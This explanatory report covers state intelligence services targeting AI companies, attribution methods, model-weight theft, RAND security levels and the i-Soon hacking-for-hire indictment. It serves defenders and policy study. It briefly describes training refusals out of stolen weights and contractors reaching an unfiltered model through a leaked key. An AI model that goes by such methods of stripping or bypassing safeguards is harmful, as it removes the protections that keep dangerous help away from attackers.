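# Foreign intelligence services as attackers of AI and technology companies, and why companies turn to the NSA, FBI and DHS

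## Which foreign and domestic agencies are involved, and how is an attack traced to a state?

Several governments run intelligence services that break into American technology companies, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have to guard against them too. American companies describe China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) and Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS), among others, as attackers. The companies turn to US government agencies for help. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps defend American networks. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates crimes and foreign spying inside the United States. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) warns and advises companies through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

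The NSA and the MSS both collect secrets from foreign computers. For an American company, the difference is whose orders each agency follows and which laws bind it. Chinese officials see the threat as coming from the United States. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister who runs the MSS, named two American AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as risks to China's critical infrastructure. He did not claim that anyone had used them against China.

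### China: the ministry, the military and the police

The Chinese government created the Ministry of State Security (MSS) in 1983 by merging the Central Investigation Department, an intelligence body, with the counter-intelligence parts of the police ministry. According to testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, the MSS handles counter-intelligence at home, non-military intelligence abroad and some political security. It is formally a government ministry, but Martin writes that in practice it reports to the Communist Party's top political-legal body. Its provincial and city bureaus answer both to the ministry and to the local government and party committee, so "the MSS" in a news report may mean one of these provincial offices. MSS officers also have police powers and can search and detain people without a warrant. Outsiders know little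 about the size of its staff, and their estimates run from 110,000 to 800,000.

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has its own hackers, who answer to the Central Military Commission. Older accounts, such as Chen's testimony (2022), place them in the Strategic Support Force, which the PLA abolished on 19 April 2024 and split into three arms. One of these, the Cyberspace Force, has a Cyberspace Operations Base that oversees offensive hacking, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Cyberspace Force* (2025). Kozy (2022), another witness, thought the Ministry of State Security (MSS) had in many ways overtaken the military, whose earlier intrusions he called "smash-and-grab". The Jamestown Foundation judges that military hackers have become much more skilled and disciplined over the past ten years, so the gap may well be smaller than Kozy's phrase suggests.

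The Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, has provincial detachments that guard domestic networks, but Chen also counts it with the Ministry of State Security (MSS) and the military among the state's three most prominent hacking bodies. Evidence that an intruder worked for a civilian Chinese agency therefore doesn't, on its own, show that the agency was the MSS.

### Iran: the ministry and the Guards

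In 1983–84, the MOIS replaced an intelligence office under the prime minister. The minister sits in the president's cabinet, but by custom the Supreme Leader, the country's highest authority, must approve the appointment. The ministry spies abroad, hunts foreign spies at home, and watches, arrests and interrogates critics of the government. Its hacking also targets critics. The Times of Israel's *US, UK and Netherlands issue joint advisory on Iran-linked spyware* describes a spyware family, CHOSEN BRICK, that steals messages and can switch on a device's microphone. British officials said that Iranian state-linked hackers sent it to dissidents, activists and journalists, and the FBI named the MOIS as the user. Some of the stolen material later appeared under the name Handala Hack, a persona that has also claimed attacks on American companies.

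Iran's new rulers founded the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) in 1979 as a military force, separate from the regular army, to protect the revolution. It answers to the Supreme Leader, not to the president's ministers. Since 2009 it has had its own Intelligence Organization, which some analysts consider at least as powerful as the Ministry of Intelligence. The IRGC also runs its own hackers. A 2014 Iranian count put the number of the country's intelligence agencies at sixteen. Attributing an attack to "Iranian state hackers" is therefore incomplete, because the two main candidates, the IRGC and the ministry, answer to different leaders and may want different things from the same victim.

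### The American agencies

President Truman set up the NSA within the Defense Department in 1952. It gathers intelligence from foreign communications, protects the government's most sensitive networks and publishes technical warnings for everyone else, but it can't arrest anyone. Executive Order 12333 governs its work abroad. Lin points out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a Hoover Institution essay, that American law puts few limits on spying against foreigners outside the country unless Americans are caught up in it. Electronic surveillance inside the country falls under a stricter law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The target must be a foreign power or its agent and must be using, or about to use, the place or line being monitored, and gathering foreign intelligence must be a significant purpose of the surveillance.

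The FBI, founded in 1908 and part of the Justice Department, is the agency that can act most freely on American soil. Its agents can search premises and seize servers with a warrant, compel communications providers to hand over stored records, and make arrests. Justice Department lawyers decide whether to prosecute. The FBI is also an intelligence agency, though companies sometimes think of it only as the police. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, Gabbard (2026), then the Director of National Intelligence, introduced the directors of the FBI and NSA as colleagues joining her to brief the House intelligence committee.

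Congress created DHS in 2002, after the attacks of September 11, and CISA within it in 2018. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix their systems, but it mainly offers private companies warnings, advice and, if they ask, technical help. Other parts of DHS, such as the Secret Service, employ criminal investigators.

The agencies often publish together. The FBI's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) is a joint advisory, a public warning with technical detail for defenders, written with the NSA and the Cyber National Mission Force, a military unit. The contact note on its first page shows how they divide the work. Reports of suspicious activity go to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center or a local field office, while the NSA takes requests from its own clients and cybersecurity questions.

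### From a trace to an accusation

Attribution means judging who carried out an attack. In an example Lin invented, someone takes over a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from the home computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas, which an intruder controls from a keyboard in Greece. The intruder is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group, and the head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service who was having trouble with the San Francisco site. Investigators can answer "who did it?" with a machine, a person, or the party they hold responsible, and evidence for one answer doesn't settle the next. Technical work may lead them to the Greek computer, but whether to blame Greece, China, the crime group or Russia is partly a political decision.

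Investigators start with what the intruder left on the victim's machines, such as log entries, malicious files and the internet addresses those files contact. Each address points to another computer, and investigators try to follow the chain back. If the next computer is in Arkansas, the FBI can subpoena the internet provider for the subscriber's name and then get a warrant. If it is in Brazil, the Americans need Brazilian help, or an intelligence agency has to gain access on its own. Attackers know this and add more computers to the chain. According to the FBI, the QTFY hackers built a product called QTRouter that passed their traffic through commercial proxy services and through hacked internet-connected devices, making it look like ordinary users' traffic.

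The chain often breaks, so investigators also compare the intrusion with earlier ones. Hackers keep using code, servers and domain names that work, so a match suggests the same people are responsible. Lin treats a match only as a useful clue. QTFY's members, for example, bought and sold exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and access to victims' networks through freelance brokers in China, so unrelated hackers may end up with the same tools. And if the earlier attribution was wrong, relying on a match repeats the mistake.

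An intruder's habits also provide evidence. If the intruder types commands only during office hours in one time zone, there are fewer likely suspects, though Beijing keeps the same time as Taiwan, Singapore and Perth. Investigators look at keyboard language, misspellings and user names that appear elsewhere on the web, and ask who would want what the intruder took. A patient attacker can fake any of this, but faking all of it for years is much harder. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, a guide for practitioners, sorts the evidence into victim, targeting intent, tradecraft, tooling, identity artefacts and infrastructure, and treats attribution as depending on how they fit together.

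The best-known public example is from 2013, when the American security firm Mandiant described a group it called APT1. According to Lin, Mandiant traced large volumes of traffic to blocks of internet addresses in Shanghai and found that most of the intruders' remote sessions used a simplified Chinese keyboard setting. The victims' industries matched those that China had marked as strategic. Mandiant then found a military unit in the same area, Unit 61398, which had a similar mission and resources and was recruiting English speakers with hacking skills. Mandiant never established the hackers' real names with any certainty. It conceded one alternative explanation, that a secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers had been doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. Nobody could rule that out with public evidence, but it seems unlikely.

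Governments can add evidence that the public cannot see, such as intercepted messages, a spy in a minister's office, or monitoring software planted in advance on networks an attacker is likely to use. Such software reportedly helped the United States blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Outsiders have to take conclusions based on secret evidence on trust. In October 2016, DHS and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that Russia was behind the theft and publication of Democratic Party material but gave no evidence, according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*. This is common. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a German study from 2023, found that the governments it examined only occasionally mentioned technical evidence and rarely gave a level of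 confidence.

When analysts state their confidence, the words have set meanings. In the American intelligence guidelines that Lin quotes, "high confidence" generally means that the information is good or the question allows a solid judgement, though the judgement can still be wrong. "Moderate" means that the information is credible and plausible but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher rating. "Low" means that the information is fragmentary or doubtful, or that the analysts have real worries about their sources. Security companies borrow the scale with small changes, as Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* does openly. A reader also has to check which claim the words apply to. In the CHOSEN BRICK case, The Times of Israel reports, the agencies said that Iran "almost certainly" uses cyber operations to help suppress people it sees as threats. That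 is a strong claim about Iranian policy, but it doesn't by itself establish who broke into any one phone.

Much of the public evidence comes from companies. Lin notes that they can publish what governments keep secret, and that other analysts can check it. But companies also have a reason to publish quickly, because a dramatic report is good advertising, and no outside body reviews their reports first. Officials may also have quietly told a company where to look.

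### Why one group has several names

Kozy refers to two hacking groups by two names each, "TURBINE PANDA/APT26" and "WICKED PANDA/APT41". The first name in each pair comes from the security firm CrowdStrike, which uses "Panda" for Chinese groups and "Kitten" for Iranian ones. The APT numbers come from Mandiant, and APT stands for "advanced persistent threat". Microsoft now uses weather terms, with "Typhoon" for China and "Sandstorm" for Iran, so the group it once called Hafnium is now Silk Typhoon.

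Branding partly explains why vendors use different names for the same group, but a better reason is that each firm sees only its own customers' networks. It groups the files, servers and habits that seem to belong together into a cluster, and another firm with other customers draws the boundary elsewhere. Firms also take attribution to different stages. DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution* describes a range from clusters of technical behaviour, with no claim about who is behind them, to a named actor. So a slash between two names means "roughly the same", and a vendor's name for a group is a label for evidence, which may cover part of an agency, a contractor, or two teams sharing a server. Occasionally the name comes from the hackers themselves, as with QTFY.

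### How close was the state?

Tying a group to a country still leaves open what the government did. Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, a paper for the Atlantic Council in Washington, complained of "attribution fixation", the belief that analysts can't judge which nation lay behind an attack until the technical forensics are in, and he proposed grading the state's involvement. Lin uses a short version of Healey's scale, which runs from a state that forbids hacking but can't stop it up to a state that does the hacking itself. It puts hiring and ordering hackers on a single rung. With that rung split in two, and the state that can't enforce its own ban left off, there are five:

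1. Tolerated: the government lets the hackers carry on and doesn't prosecute them.
2. Encouraged: officials praise the hackers or quietly pass them information and suggestions, without hiring them.
3. Contracted: a state body pays a firm or freelancers for intrusions, access or tools.
4. Directed: officials choose the target and tell people outside the service to attack it.
5. Carried out by officers: the state's own intelligence or military staff do the hacking.

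APT1 belongs on the fifth rung if Mandiant was right. QTFY is harder to place. The FBI and its partners attribute the group to a Nanjing company, founded in 2018, that has business relationships with MSS units. They say its members, some of them former PLA personnel, used their contacts to win contracts for targeting critical infrastructure, which belongs on the third rung. But the agencies list the targets and software flaws in the group's attacks, including the theft of data from more than 300 organisations in 2024, without naming the customer for each, so some of the attacks could have been private business. They also found signs that government personnel in four parts of China had used QTRouter themselves, and whatever those people did with it belongs on the fifth rung.

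Lin notes that a state might carry out espionage itself but forbid destructive attacks, so a level of state involvement describes an operation better than it describes a government. States also disagree on how involved a government must be before it is legally to blame. According to *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, the most advanced states no longer find it hard to identify the machines behind an intrusion, but assigning legal responsibility to a person, an organisation or a state remains hard because the few rules that exist are so open to interpretation.

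## What would a foreign intelligence service take from an AI company, and can the company stop it?

A provincial bureau of the MSS, a contractor such as QTFY and a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards could all break into the same AI company and take different things, depending on what each could use at home.

### What there is to take

The best-known target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which requires heavy spending on computing and data. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By late 2026 the most powerful models needed billions of dollars of investment, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). A thief avoids that expense but still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture,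 which it may be possible to work out from the weights. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per 750 words, approximately.

Stealing a model's weights also removes the developer's control over how the model is used. A company that sells access to a model can refuse to help with a cyberattack and close the account of anyone who keeps asking, but it can't do either with a stolen copy. Developers train some refusals into the model, and whoever holds the weights can train them out again. The MSS has another reason to be interested, because its minister has named Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a danger to Chinese infrastructure. Some weights also belong to models that the company hasn't released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*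 (2026).

Training methods may be worth more than weights to a service that wants its own country to build good models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, some of which only a few researchers know. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a laboratory whose methods are sixteen months out of date needs four times as much computing for the same result. A stolen method can also improve every model the thief trains afterwards, though it does not provide a finished one. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns from their judgements. A rival could have benefited in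 this way by obtaining the technique before its inventors published it.

A stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. China has AI companies that could use one quickly. Iran would probably find it harder, though it could pass the method to a better-equipped partner. Methods also lose their value, some within weeks, because other laboratories find the same thing or something better.

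Source code matters partly because some methods are too complicated to explain in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention training systems that run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and a spy who wanted one would need the code itself. The code would also show an intruder how the company's internal systems work, perhaps including those that protect the weights.

Other intelligence officers are more interested in customer data. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, lawsuits and employers' plans, and office workers paste in whole documents. Iran's intelligence ministry, the MOIS, hunts the government's critics. A record of what one exile asked a chatbot, and from which internet address, might be more useful to it than a model that Iran lacked the chips to run.

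Businesses also connect AI systems to their own mailboxes, databases and code, which requires giving those systems passwords or digital keys. RAND lists suppliers among the ways into a company, and an AI company supplies many others. An intruder who found the right keys at an AI company could use them to get into a bank or a ministry without stealing the model.

The last target is the company's unpublished discoveries. According to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, the NSA said on 2 December 2026 that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, while a joint statement with other American officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Accounts differ on how far the discoveries go. Gupta writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*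 that the two companies had developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards. ProtoThema describes only a concern that the strongest models could solve the mathematical problems on which some encryption rests. The officials' public wording doesn't settle whether the companies have a working tool or only a promising piece of mathematics, and there is a large gap between the two.

Either would be valuable to a spy service. Much encryption depends on problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers behind a given product. Intelligence services copy encrypted messages that they can't yet read and store them until they can, which is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A mathematical shortcut for solving these problems would let a service read years of old diplomatic and commercial messages. Switching to stronger encryption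 protects new messages but not those already copied, and the switch will take years. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) reports that an order issued in June gives the most important American systems until the end of 2030 to change how they set up encryption keys and until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures. After the NSA's warning, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies urging everyone to switch immediately, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah.

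So the loss from a break-in at an AI company may fall largely on people who have never dealt with it.

### How long does it take to copy a model?

A mathematical shortcut or a training trick fits in an e-mail. Model weights are much larger, and their size is the defenders' main advantage in protecting them.

If a model has one trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers) and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A thief would need about 2.2 hours to move it at one gigabit (one billion bits) per second, and a little over nine days at ten megabits per second.

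| Speed out of the network | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

An intruder can copy about a terabyte in two and a half hours over a gigabit connection, but needs about ten days at ten megabits per second. Limiting outgoing traffic to the slower speed therefore gives the company's staff more than a week to notice a steady stream of data going to an unusual destination and cut it off, though the limit does little good if nobody is monitoring the traffic.

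The limit has to cover all data leaving the place where the weights are stored. If the company limits each server separately, an intruder who controls ten of them can copy the weights in less than one day instead of nine. The limit also has to keep working after an intruder takes over a server, because the intruder can then usually change the server's settings. For this reason, RAND asks for limits built into hardware at its fourth security level. A thief can also shrink the file, for example by storing each parameter in half a byte, which halves the copying time but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

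A limit of ten megabits per second on outgoing data would let through 1.25 million bytes, or roughly 200,000 words of English, every second. A group of machines that only sent text answers to customers could serve a lot of people below that limit. It would be harder on researchers, who move saved copies of models between machines all the time, and on services that send out pictures or video. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The arithmetic supports the first group for machines that only send text, but much less so inside a research laboratory.

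Traffic limits also don't stop someone who carries the data out by hand, such as on a one-terabyte memory stick, or who finds a second copy of the weights on a badly guarded machine. They don't prevent distillation either, in which a rival trains a model on another model's outputs without needing to break in.

They are almost useless for protecting methods. The twenty experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worried most about human spying, including employees who reveal things in casual conversation or at conferences. Participants thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism behind today's language models could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that a company's internal AI tools, such as coding assistants that can read all its code, might show employees material from projects they aren't allowed to see.

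### RAND's attackers and levels

How well a company should guard its weights depends on who might try to steal them, so RAND studied the attackers first. It interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get the weights, from stolen passwords and bribery to an armed break-in. It then sorted attacking operations into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand the class with the same number.

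| Class | Who typically attacks | People and time | Budget for one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy victims | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
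| 4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, in their ordinary work | 100 people with varied skills, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders fit awkwardly in the third class. A disgruntled researcher has far less than a million dollars but already has a badge and a login. RAND grouped insiders with attackers who have that much money because defending against either costs about the same.

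One country can run operations of several classes. RAND thinks that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 operations of the fourth class in a year, but only a handful of the fifth. A small contractor working for the MSS on a deadline might manage nothing above the third. So an AI company worried about China has to guess whether Chinese services would use one of their few fifth-class operations to steal its weights, or one of their many fourth-class ones.

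In a press release, RAND (2024) illustrated the study's probabilities with the example of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model. An amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of success, and the most capable state more than 80 per cent. These figures are rounded expert estimates for an ordinary technology company with basic protection. They also count an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even when several more steps remain. The chance of stealing the model is therefore a good deal lower, though a state can try more than once.

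The first two levels cover measures that any well-run company should take, such as installing updates promptly, requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping weights on guarded servers and off laptops. Level 3 adds stronger protection against insiders. The company keeps the weights in a few central places on dedicated machines, and people work with them through software that makes copying difficult. More than one person has to approve sensitive actions. The company runs a programme to detect insider threats and hires outside experts to attack its systems, giving them access to its designs and code. It also needs two independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose everything.

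At level 4 the company stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points, because it assumes a state will have "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. It isolates the storage of weights, sets the hardware limits on outgoing data described above and uses confidential computing. This keeps the weights encrypted outside a protected part of the processor, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. The company also bans personal devices near the machines, tests the integrity of some employees and vets its investors. Its security staff must have dealt with intelligence agencies before and be able to find zero-days themselves, and they must regularly try to steal the company's own weights. There are four independent layers of security.

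Level 5 puts the weights, except those in use for customers, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Nobody enters unsupervised, and even people with permission can't carry large amounts of data out of the room. Hardware and software come from inside the company or from extremely reliable suppliers. There are eight independent layers of protection, and the protection matches what the American government requires for its most secret material. RAND wrote in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible", because some of the necessary equipment didn't exist, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security agencies. People are still working out what it would involve, and a first version of a detailed standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026.

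The experts broadly agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND took a position between these. A company that reached level 4 would have good reason to feel safer but could not prove that it was safe. RAND defines even level 5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by leading states.

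### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that both companies were at or just below level 3, citing security assessments and two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah. Reuters couldn't verify the story independently. If the rating is right, the companies can probably cope with criminals. They would be in trouble against the fourth class, an intelligence service doing its normal work, and an operation from the fifth class would be much bigger still.

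Who made the assessments is less clear than the headlines suggested. Anthropic told Reuters that they came from RAND, which had no access to Anthropic's systems, The Straits Times reports. RAND didn't answer Reuters' questions. The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched how the two companies protect themselves, as saying that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Without access, an assessor has to rely on interviews, published documents and what insiders will say, and can easily miss a good defence or a bad gap. Anthropic says that it discloses little about its security controls so as not to help attackers. That is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the rating is too harsh.

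Better evidence comes from Anthropic itself. According to Gupta, its 186-page risk report, published in August 2026, acknowledged that its protections weren't sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. This fits the reported rating and may even support Rosen's harsher version, because RAND's level 3 is supposed to hold against insiders. Whether it does depends on what Anthropic means by "sophisticated" and who counts as an insider. An employee working alone belongs in the third class, but one whom the MSS has recruited, trained and equipped is probably a problem for level 4. AI developers also rent much of their computing from cloud companies, and some of those companies' staff can presumably get close to the machines.

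The same report describes a break-in by people with far fewer resources than a spy service. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that a few contractors at outside firms that label data for Anthropic used a flaw to obtain a digital key, which let them reach models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which was running without the filters that block dangerous requests about biology. The unauthorized access lasted several weeks, and the contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the break-in from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data. Still, two weeks with an unfiltered model would give a thief a fair part of what they would want from stealing the weights, and RAND's level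 3 already calls for suppliers to be as secure as the company they serve.

Anthropic replied in December that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, that more was needed, and that guarding the most powerful models against states was a national security problem for government and industry together. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli news report, a spokesman said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and put strict limits on the computers its developers use. OpenAI neither disputed the rating nor offered another in its reply to the Financial Times, which, as ProtoThema relays, said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

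The reported ratings cover only these two companies. Anthropic said in August that it didn't believe any leading AI developer had reached the level of security needed against states. It may well be right, but it can't inspect its competitors, and a company admitting a weakness has a reason to say that others share it. ynet points out that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

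### Why haven't they gone higher?

Part of the reason is technical. Customers use these models over the internet at all hours, so a company has to keep the weights in use on machines that handle outside requests. RAND called for new devices that would let a model answer questions without exposing its weights, and the lack of them was one reason it thought level 5 was out of reach in 2024.

The main reason is that the measures slow people down. Rosen said that isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting what employees can reach could slow the development of models. Some of the experts in 2024 insisted that a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others replied that so deep a cut was neither necessary nor feasible. A researcher who has to ask two colleagues and wait for a review before each experiment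 will run fewer experiments, and companies under pressure to release new models soon notice.

Protecting methods would be even harder, because they are in people's heads. At the fourth level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, the company controls its staff's foreign travel, requires them to report relationships and lets them work remotely only from approved places. At the fifth, nobody works on protected methods from home, some employees may have to live on site, and nobody can work in two of the most secret areas at once. That last rule would especially hinder AI research, because people often get results by combining ideas from several areas. Researchers who can easily find another job might not accept any of these rules.

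The experts in that study largely agreed on whether strong protection was needed and on its price, but not on whether it was worth the price for a particular company. Those from ordinary computer security doubted the value of measures like soundproof rooms, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential. An outsider can't easily settle this, but the intelligence experts have seen more of what state services do.

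Some of the measures, such as constructing a shielded building or hiring a staff with security clearances, also take years, so a company that waits until a foreign service is clearly targeting it will start too late.

### Help from the state, or orders from it?

Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies would need more support from the American government, including classified threat assessments and specialised security expertise. The case for this is strongest at the top of the scale, because a private security team can't know which undisclosed flaws the MSS is using this year, and the government might. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and proposes a national effort to get American AI systems to the highest level.

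Gupta quotes Anne Neuberger as saying that the AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" about security. Neuberger was a deputy national security adviser, led intelligence operations at the NSA before that, and is among the experts RAND thanked in 2024. A company has little commercial reason to consider the harm a theft would do to others, such as the governments whose old messages a stolen shortcut might open. It also loses customers if it slows down to improve security and its competitors don't. A rule that binds every AI company in a country would keep them from losing customers to each other this way, but not to competitors in China.

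Both arguments have merit, but at different levels of security. In 2024 RAND listed measures that AI companies should take first, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and setting up programmes against insider threats. All were feasible within a year, but few companies had adopted them. The 2026 study likewise finds that a company could probably reach the third level of protection for methods without the state's help and still be a recognisable business. If two of the richest AI companies were still at or below level 3 in December 2026, a shortage of classified briefings probably wasn't the main cause, which supports Neuberger. Rosen's argument is stronger between level 3 and level 5, because companies may not be able to vet staff, check hardware or build the necessary sites without the government, and a law requiring measures they can't take wouldn't make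 anyone safer.

Requirements also need someone to check them. In a separate study of how industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care enforce security standards, RAND found that a working system needs capable leadership and institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. AI companies mostly describe their own security, and the one outside rating reported in newspapers apparently came from people without inside access. An official inspector could see what RAND couldn't and keep the details secret, which would answer Anthropic's worry about informing attackers.

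But the inspector would then hold a file on the weak points of every leading AI company, which foreign services would want. The government's own security record is not reassuring. On the same day as the Financial Times story, the New York Times reported that American officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaking into several agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to The Straits Times. The Chinese embassy responded that China opposes hacking and accused others of spreading disinformation.

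## How does China's Ministry of State Security work against technology companies?

Private Chinese companies and freelancers do much of the hacking that American officials blame on the MSS. The ministry's provincial and city bureaus hire some of them, while others steal first and look for a buyer afterwards. Most of what the public knows about this comes from American indictments, which are accusations that a grand jury approves after hearing only the prosecution. The indictments contain a lot of detail about methods and victims but usually much less about what the MSS itself did.

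### A market in stolen mailboxes

The best-documented contractor is Anxun Information Technology, known as i-Soon, which started in Shanghai around 2010. Its internal documents leaked in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *US Indicts China's iSoon 'Hackers-for-Hire' Operatives*. The Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment*, which a Manhattan court made public in March 2025, accuses eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers of breaking into email accounts, phones, servers and websites between about 2016 and 2023. The company had more than 100 employees at times and took in tens of millions of dollars in 2021. Its executives expected revenue of about $75 million by 2025.

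i-Soon's main customers were government agencies. Prosecutors say that it worked with at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the police ministry, but they don't give separate totals for the two. The bureaus sometimes operate independently of one another, which let i-Soon sell to several of them. In February 2017 i-Soon broke into a Hong Kong newspaper executive's email account on police orders and gave a police officer data from it. In May it gave data from the same account to the MSS.

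i-Soon charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each mailbox it successfully broke into, and more if the customer wanted the contents analysed. Because it charged by the mailbox, the company apparently carried the cost of failed attempts.

In some cases in the indictment, an officer named a target and i-Soon attacked it. In others, i-Soon or someone close to it broke in first and then looked for a customer.

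| Target | Who started it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| New York newspaper opposed to the Communist Party, 2016–17 | A police officer in Chengdu ordered an attack on its website | The police later bought a list of internet addresses in China that had visited the site |
| Taiwan's foreign ministry, 2018 | An associate of i-Soon obtained access to several mailboxes | The MSS bought the access and was especially interested in messages to and from the US State Department |
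| American religious organisation with millions of members, 2022–23 | i-Soon, apparently unprompted | i-Soon offered the MSS and the police access to the mailboxes, and at least one of them responded with further directions |
| New York State Assembly, 2022 | i-Soon, apparently unprompted | i-Soon tried to interest several MSS offices with an email from members of a religious group that China bans |
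| South Korea's foreign ministry, 2022 | An associate of i-Soon obtained access to several mailboxes | A former i-Soon executive offered the access to the MSS, but the associate couldn't get back in |

When an officer names the target, the attack is on the fourth rung of the ladder of state involvement, "directed". When i-Soon steals first and looks for a buyer later, the government is at most tolerating or encouraging the break-in. Once a bureau pays, the government becomes a customer, which is close to the third rung, "contracted". The traces on the victim's servers could look identical in both cases.

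Calling i-Soon's hackers "MSS hackers" is only partly right. In the individual incidents that prosecutors describe, the officers who gave orders were mostly police, and the MSS appears mainly as a buyer. The two officials prosecutors charged, one based in Chengdu and the other in Shenzhen, were also police.

i-Soon also sold hacking tools. One program for Microsoft Outlook and another for Gmail created a deceptive link and copied the victim's mailbox when the victim clicked it. Prosecutors say both could, at least in some cases, get past multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Another program could take over a Twitter account without the password and post from it. Police in Shanghai used the Gmail program together with i-Soon's staff in 2018. The company also trained police employees to hack on their own.

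i-Soon's methods relied heavily on patience. Its rules for deceptive emails told staff, three times in a row, not to send them in batches, and to chat with the target before sending a link. In October 2017 it nevertheless sent emails linking to a fake login page to more than 100 accounts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service, and got nothing. A former employee tried a similar trick on about 63 accounts at the Commerce Department and its trade agency in 2018. That failed too, partly because the trade agency used multi-factor authentication.

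The victims in this indictment are mostly news organisations, government bodies, a university and critics of the Chinese government. Technology companies appear mainly because they make the email, phone and social media products that i-Soon learned to break into.

### Hackers in business for themselves

In another case made public the same day, the Justice Department's *Indictment* of Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai accuses the two men of hacking technology companies, defence contractors and local governments between 2018 and 2020, then selling the data or access to the networks. One victim was a technology company with more than 400 employees whose customers included American intelligence agencies. Another ran email and internet phone services for other businesses, and the hackers got into its network with passwords stolen from its customers.

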